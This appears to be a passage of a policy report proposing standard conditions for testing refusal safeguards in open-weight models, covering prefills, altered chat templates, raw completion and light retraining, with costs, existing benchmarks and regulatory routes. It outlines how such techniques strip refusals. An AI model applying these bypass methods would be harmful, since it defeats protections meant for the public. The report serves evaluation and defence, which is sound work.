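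| Hostile system prompt | Replaces it with a fixed instruction to help with everything | Programming interface |
| Fixed prefill | Starts every answer with the same short text | Programming interface that accepts prefills |
| Altered template | Swaps the markers for those of another common format | The weights |
| Raw completion | Removes all the markers | The weights |
| Tailored prefill | Searches for the most effective opening within a fixed budget | The weights and some skill |
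| Light retraining | Trains the model on a fixed set of 1,000 examples | The weights and rented computing power |

All of these conditions use plainly worded requests. NIST's draft and the EU's Code already name adversarial prompting, so a developer would run jailbreak tests in addition to this set.

Most of the conditions change one setting at a time, which makes it clear what caused a failure. Real attackers combine changes, so in the tailored condition the tester should also be free to choose the system prompt, and to pick the best combination on one set of requests before measuring it on another. The tester has to repeat this search for each model, so the time limit matters most in this condition. Eight hours of work by one experienced tester would be a reasonable starting point, but that figure is a judgment.

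Every developer who relies on refusals should run the fixed prefill, given the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The tailored prefill then tests whether a model that passes has only learned to resist that one text.

If the altered template uses another model's markers, a standards body can define the change the same way for every model, though it may be a mild test for some of them.

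Results from tests with altered templates or raw completion also need a category for unusable answers, which are neither harmful nor refusals. Without its usual markers, a model may continue the user's question, repeat itself or write nonsense. If 40 percent of answers are harmful, 10 percent are refusals and 50 percent are unusable, a developer who counts everything that isn't harmful as safe would report 60 percent as safe. But an attacker who got an unusable answer would try again until the model wrote something usable.

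For light retraining, the standard would have to specify the training examples, the number of passes through them and the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. The figure of 1,000 examples comes from the earlier finding that this many harmless ones can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour. Developers who claim that their safeguards resist tampering would also test direct edits to the weights.

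If a developer's sole argument for release is that the model has low ability, the developer would need only the retraining condition, to check that the refusals are gone before the capability test.

### What the tests would cost

Testing every combination of settings quickly requires a large number of runs. With 3 system prompts, 3 templates, 3 prefills and 2 sampling settings, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Making 500 requests five times each under every combination would produce 135,000 responses. All of these numbers are illustrative.

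| | Full grid | Eight fixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 54 | 8 |
| Answers at 500 requests and 5 attempts | 135,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens at 1,000 per answer | 135 million | 20 million |
| Judgments with three scores per answer | 405,000 | 60,000 |
| Answers added by one more template | 45,000 | 2,500 |

The eight conditions need about 15 percent as many answers as the grid, and they include raw completion and retraining, which the grid leaves out. The reduction in total work and computing is smaller, because the table omits the work of finding a tailored prefill and the computing needed to retrain a very large model. Either design would need additional tests with harmless requests to check for excessive refusals.

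The grid can find harmful combinations that the eight conditions miss, and a developer can search it with fewer answers by working in stages. Timm and colleagues first tried their 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests each, then tested the promising ones on more requests, and used the full set of 360 only for those that still worked. The first stage took 60,000 answers per model, while testing every jailbreak on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000.

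A developer could do something similar by running 50 requests once under each of the 54 combinations, which takes 2,700 answers, and then giving the three worst combinations the full test, for a total of 10,200 answers. This would catch large failures, but a combination with a true harmful-compliance rate of 2 percent would give no harmful answers in the first stage about 36 percent of the time. Two laboratories could also end up running the full test on different combinations. The fixed conditions are therefore better for comparing models, and the staged search is a good addition for a developer looking for weaknesses in its own model.

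Testers can also save money by choosing requests more carefully. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Item response theory, which test designers also use for school exams, estimates how much each question reveals about the person or model answering it. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough when each was chosen based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent.

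Trying ten requests five times each under all eight conditions would take only 400 answers. But ten refusals to ten different requests alone leave an upper bound of about 26 percent on the failure rate. The method is better suited to ranking models or spotting a change than to showing that failures are rare. A question that separates models well under the default settings may also separate them poorly when every answer starts with a prefill, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis for each condition.

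### What existing benchmarks and protocols already fix

Several projects have settled parts of this specification, but those that define attacks mostly focus on the user's message. MLCommons comes closest to a shared industry test. Goel and colleagues first measure how often a model answers safely, then apply public jailbreaks to the same kind of requests and measure again with the same grader and grade bands. They call the difference between the two results the Resilience Gap. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary test.

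Test results should always show a gap alongside the two rates used to calculate it. If an attack lowers one model's safe answers from 99 to 85 percent and another's from 60 to 55 percent, the second model has the smaller gap but gives harmful answers three times as often under attack.

MLCommons' first jailbreak results, from October 2025, covered only unnamed open-weight models, but the attacks used only what a person could enter through an ordinary interface. Maple and colleagues keep that limit in the February 2026 version, where they assume the attacker has no access to the weights, the system prompt or the deployment settings beyond what the interface exposes. They sort attacks into four families: small changes to the wording, encoded or reformatted text, explicit attempts to override the rules, and the arrangement of instructions within a message. This excludes prefills and altered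 chat templates. In the MLCommons papers, "template-based" attacks are those that use reusable wording in the user's message.

MLCommons had planned a full version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June it still listed the benchmark as a draft. The benchmark's paired design would suit the eight conditions well, with the developer default as the baseline and a separate gap measured from it for each of the other seven.

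*Toward a safer future*, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on December 1, 2026, introduces a safety index that handles safety filters in a way that better suits downloaded weights. The company runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate filters, and tests hosted models through their developers' services. The index combines four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, and scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Refusals count for more, but a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

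The introduction to the index describes the attacks in the new test only as "common adversarial techniques", so it is unclear whether they include prefills or altered templates. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later. A combined score can also hide a serious weakness. If five tests counted equally and a model scored 98 on four and 20 on the adversarial one, its average would be about 82. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would need to see the adversarial score separately.

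FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has the most complete account of requests, graders and thresholds. Its attacks can change the system prompt, earlier messages, the user's message, tools and later turns. They can include invented earlier answers in which the model seems to comply, but not text at the start of the model's next answer. Timm and colleagues tested only hosted models, and they note that people with open weights can directly manipulate how the model runs.

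| Source | Fields it settles | Prefills and altered templates |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues; Maple and colleagues | Source of requests, grading method, single turn, families of attack | Excluded |
| Artificial Analysis | Request sets, scoring, no added filters on open weights | Unclear from its introduction |
| Timm and colleagues | Model versions, reasoning level, requests, grader, thresholds, method of search | Not included |
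| Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards* | A record of the settings | Prompt template recorded; changing it left open; no prefill among the main settings |
| Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* | A plan before testing and an account of any changes to it | Left open |

The last two entries in the table are general methods for documenting evaluations. Reuel and colleagues built a reporting format and a tool that fills it in from published results. To assess whether others could reproduce a result, the tool checks for settings such as the temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template and use of reasoning. Across about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of the basic settings. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent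 threshold about half the time.

The format is designed to let evaluators leave fields blank, which makes sense for a tool that has to accept whatever people publish. A standard test condition would have to be stricter, because a safeguard result can be impossible to interpret if the template or prefill isn't reported.

Complete records still wouldn't stop a developer from running eight conditions and publishing only the best five. In their protocol, Carro and colleagues address this with pre-registration, in which evaluators record their plan before they collect results and later explain any departures from it. Medical researchers do the same for clinical trials, where companies also have an incentive to hide unfavourable findings. Two of the protocol's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, but the protocol is an academic proposal, not Commission guidance.

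For an open-weight model, the plan would set the conditions, the requests, the failure threshold and how much effort to put into finding a tailored prefill before the developer saw any answers. Otherwise, a developer could stop searching for a prefill after an hour without success, or keep changing the template until it found one that the model resisted. The plan can still let the tester try another template if the altered one produces mostly nonsense, provided the published results include both and explain the change.

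## Who could adopt standard conditions, and what speaks against fixing them?

No developer has to test under the eight conditions unless an official body adopts them or similar ones. American guidelines and documents from the International Network would be voluntary. A harmonised European standard would have the most legal weight but could take years. The quickest route with any legal effect is probably guidance from the EU's AI Office on how to interpret the existing Code of Practice.

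### American and international guidelines

NIST says CAISI expects to follow its draft on automated benchmarks with voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. Safeguard tests would be an obvious subject, but NIST doesn't appear to have announced a guideline on them.

Two recent drafts cover related topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces one of them, on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user. ("SI" is the government's new term for AI.) Refusals can distort an uplift study just as they distort a capability test, so commenters could ask NIST to have researchers state the system prompt, the template and whether refusals were active.

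The other draft, which NIST (2026) released on November 9, offers a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents. It sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST intends the vocabulary to inform later standards and is taking comments until December 18. The final version would be a good place to distinguish prefilling the answer from prefilling the reasoning.

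Adoption by NIST wouldn't oblige anyone to run the tests, but legislation could later do so. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, points out that lawmakers have begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, such as Colorado's AI law. Large developers in California would also have to explain how they had taken a national standard into account.

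The International Network can work fairly quickly. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations by February 2026 and issued their best-practice document in July. They left red-teaming to possible later publications. NIST reports that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, so a Network document on safeguard tests may have to wait for an American draft. It would not bind any of the ten members, but the EU, which is a member, could use it as evidence of the state of the art.

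### The EU Code, European standards and ISO

A revision of the Code could add the eight conditions to what signatories commit to do. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the first review should come by the middle of 2027. In a statement at the front of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to give continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

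AI Office guidance could come sooner, since it wouldn't require changing the Code's text. Under the Code's ninth recital, signatories read the chapter together with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. If the Office stated that a developer who relies on refusals must test published weights with a prefill, that would largely settle the argument over what "state of the art" means for signatories.

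The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the wording, context and purpose of the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and turns the result into a checklist. A similar report on safeguard testing could include the ten fields. The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. At the fourth meeting, the Office explained how data on real use can supplement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This is much harder for downloaded weights, which send no data back to the developer.

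A harmonised standard would help a developer more than either guidance or the Code. It would create a presumption of conformity, so the authorities would have to prove that a company had broken the rules, as the European Commission explains. The standards now in preparation cover robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical or hiring tools. The Commission has put off launching standards for general-purpose models so that it can try the Code first, as MLex reports in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

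Even after a launch, progress could be slow. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They adopted a standard on quality management on July 12, 2026, five years after the committee began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). If work on a standard for general-purpose models started in 2027 and took as long, the standard would arrive in 2032, and the Commission would then have to review it before it had legal effect.

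The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes a project on red-teaming. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but European bodies can adopt one in full, and the Code's fourth recital lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. However, an international standard may not meet European requirements. The Commission found that an existing ISO/IEC standard on AI management had different goals from the AI Act and asked for a new European one. An international standard on red-teaming could also cover only how to organise a red team, leaving each tester to choose the prefill and the template.

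### The case against prescription

Three groups that commented on NIST's 2024 misuse draft objected to much of its approach. Their arguments concern prescriptive guidance in general, since they didn't discuss prefills or chat templates.

The AI Alliance complained that NIST assumed developers could apply safety protocols that didn't exist yet, and asked for research to develop them first. On transparency, it wanted recommendations to be "flexible, not mandating specific methods that may be incompatible with certain models". But it also asked NIST to recommend that open-model developers red-team their models before release and to build on existing work such as MLCommons' benchmarks. An optional set of standard tests could fit that position.

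SIIA opposed a "one-size-fits-all approach to mitigating risks for open models". It wanted practices suited to each level of access, from fully closed models through programming interfaces and fine-tuning services to published weights. It also asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance for it existed. The eight conditions meet part of the objection to a single approach, because each is tied to the access an attacker needs. They also supply some of the technical detail that SIIA found missing.

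TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, was the most critical. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, called the draft "inherently hostile to open sourcing AI models". He mainly objected to recommendations to limit access or hold back a release, some of which a developer couldn't follow and still release open weights. He proposed separate documents for open and closed models. Separate documents are a good idea for testing too, because altered templates and retraining matter most once people have the weights.

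These comments are more persuasive about what a developer should have to do after a bad result than about how it should measure the result. Requiring developers to cancel a release whenever a prefill works would treat a model that writes rude poems like one that explains nerve agents. But developers could be required to run a specified prefill and report how often it works without any restriction on release.

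### Judging models by the risk they add

All three groups wanted NIST to put more weight on marginal risk, which it did in its 2025 draft. They took this approach from a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. In that report, the agency weighed added benefits as well. On this view, a prefill that gets dangerous instructions from a new model matters little if last year's models give the same instructions.

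Marginal risk is a sensible basis for many release decisions, but estimating it requires comparable tests. Suppose a developer finds that its new model answers 60 percent of harmful requests after a prefill, and another laboratory reported 70 percent for an older model with a different prefill. The new model might be safer, or its developer might have used a weaker prefill. If both laboratories used the same prefill, requests and grader, the two rates would be comparable. A capability test could then show whether the new model's answers are more useful to an attacker.

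The report that the three groups relied on also found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out such restrictions permanently. Standard tests would add to that evidence. The AI Office is wary of a related argument, that a company may go ahead because competitors have released unsafe models. CADE reports that the office told signatories that clauses allowing this were for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards.

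### Training for the test, and attacks that outrun it

Developers can train against a published prefill just as they can against published requests. Some of this training would be worthwhile, because people would try the published prefill. But a developer whose model then passes the test could advertise the result as proof of protection against much more than that prefill.

Keeping part of the test secret makes this harder. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 programme in which NIST tests models on data that developers can't see. The programme begins with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so it doesn't test safeguards, but NIST could test models on hidden harmful requests and prefills in the same way.

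One objection to fixing test conditions is that attacks change faster than standards. This is true of the details of attacks but less true of the kinds of attack. Researchers find new wordings all the time, and a committee that takes five years to write a document can't keep up. SIIA likewise wanted any approach to be "sufficiently flexible and agile to adapt". But old attacks often keep working, as the message that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A standard that had required a simple prefill in 2024 would probably still have exposed the weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro two years later, though it would have missed anything its drafters hadn't thought of.

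### Cost and disclosure

Small developers have the best claim to an exemption. The AI Alliance warned that costly and inconsistent frameworks would favour the largest companies, since others couldn't afford to comply. This partly supports common conditions, because one report that several governments accept is cheaper than a different report for each.

Testing a small model takes little computing time. The fixed prefill needs 2,500 answers, or 2.5 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. A graphics card that produces 1,000 tokens a second by handling many requests together would take about 42 minutes. All eight conditions would take less than six hours, not counting the retraining and the search for a tailored prefill.

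Staff time could cost more. In FAR.AI's check, its grader wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of safe answers. At that rate, 20,000 safe answers would produce 460 false alarms, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 15 hours, in addition to the eight suggested for the tailored prefill. That is little work for a large company but a noticeable burden for a university group with one doctoral student on the project.

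A standard could require small developers to test with only the fixed prefill, or exempt models with little dangerous ability. The EU's compute threshold already excludes most academic models, and the European Commission's chapter allows simpler compliance for small companies above the threshold. The burden of a failed test is harder to reduce. A small team may have no effective way to repair its model's refusals, so a rule that made release depend on passing could stop the team from publishing.

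SIIA also warned that disclosing misuse risks and how companies manage them could provide a "roadmap for malicious behavior". A list of test conditions reveals little, but the results are more sensitive because a public table of the models that comply most readily with biological requests would help malicious users choose one. Standards bodies could publish broad grades and restrict the detailed biological results, along with the wording of prefills, to regulators and approved testers. Keeping the results secret from everyone would protect the developer more than the public, because attackers can download the weights and run the tests themselves.

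### A fixed list, an outcome duty or a mixture

A regulator could require a fixed list of test conditions. It could instead require an outcome, such as "make safeguards robust enough for the planned release", and let the developer choose the tests. The EU's Code is close to this second design. A third design combines a short public list of minimum conditions with others that stay unpublished or change regularly.

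The table compares how these designs would deal with three hypothetical models whose developers rely on refusals.

| Weakness of the model | Fixed list | Outcome duty | Public minimum and changing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple prefill works, and the developer never tried one | Caught | Caught if the developer or regulator thinks of it | Caught |
| The model resists the published prefill but not others | Missed, unless the list includes a tailored search | Caught by a careful developer | Probably caught |
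| A kind of attack that appeared last month works | Missed until the next revision | Caught by a developer who follows the research | Missed until the next renewal |

The fixed list produces the most comparable results and the fewest arguments about compliance. But it also encourages developers to stop testing once they finish it, and it may require tests that are irrelevant to a particular model. An outcome duty avoids both problems if developers are careful and regulators have enough experts to challenge them. But a careless developer can run a weak test and call the result robust. The first model in the table is the most worrying case for an outcome duty because its weakness is so easy to find.

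The mixed design is the best of the three for refusals in open-weight models, provided that someone pays to maintain it. Suppose a testing body has 20 secret prefills, draws five for each model and retires each prefill after five uses. That gives 100 uses, enough for 20 models. The body then needs a new set and must check that the new prefills are about as hard to resist as the old ones. If it runs out of money, the secret part will gradually leak and the design will become a fixed list.

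Secret tests also require an outsider to test the model before release. The developer would have to hand over the weights early or provide an interface that accepts prefills and custom templates. Early access should worry an open-weight developer less than a closed one, because the weights will soon be public. For the test to be fair, the developer must be able to see the answers that led to a failure and dispute the grading. The body could publish its prefills once it retires them, so that outsiders can check whether the test was reasonable.

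The EU could require a minimum set of tests and still keep a duty based on outcomes. It could leave the Code's broad wording in place and use guidance to name two or three tests that a provider relying on refusals must run. The Code's sixth recital already supports methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a provider could propose a substitute test if it had evidence that the substitute finds the same failures.

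### Developers in other countries

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which limits what an American or European standard can achieve. The EU's AI Act has the widest legal reach, but major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, hadn't signed the EU's Code of Practice as of January 2026, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Commission could order a company with customers or staff in Europe to test its model, but it has much less influence over a laboratory that only uploads model files.

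Hosting platforms are closer to the point of release. A platform such as Hugging Face could require a completed test report before listing a large model, or label large models that lack one. Requiring a report might push developers to other platforms, and anyone could copy the files there. A label would be easier to sustain and help businesses choose between models without blocking researchers.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy, and NIST already has an agreement to support evaluation in federal procurement. A department that wants an open-weight model will often buy it as a service from an American hosting company. The contract could require that company to run the tests, so the original developer wouldn't need to cooperate. This would protect government users and perhaps influence private buyers, but it wouldn't bind people who download a model to misuse it.

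An international agreement could cover developers in every participating country, but the United States opposes international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU will keep seeking an agreement on AI security. The EU also supports a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international monitoring body, according to the report. NIST has tasked its AI centre, CAISI, with resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The United States might therefore accept shared test conditions more readily in a technical standard that CAISI helped to write than in a treaty.

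Any laboratory can download a foreign model, test it under the fixed conditions and publish comparable results, which would put some pressure on a developer that no regulator can compel.
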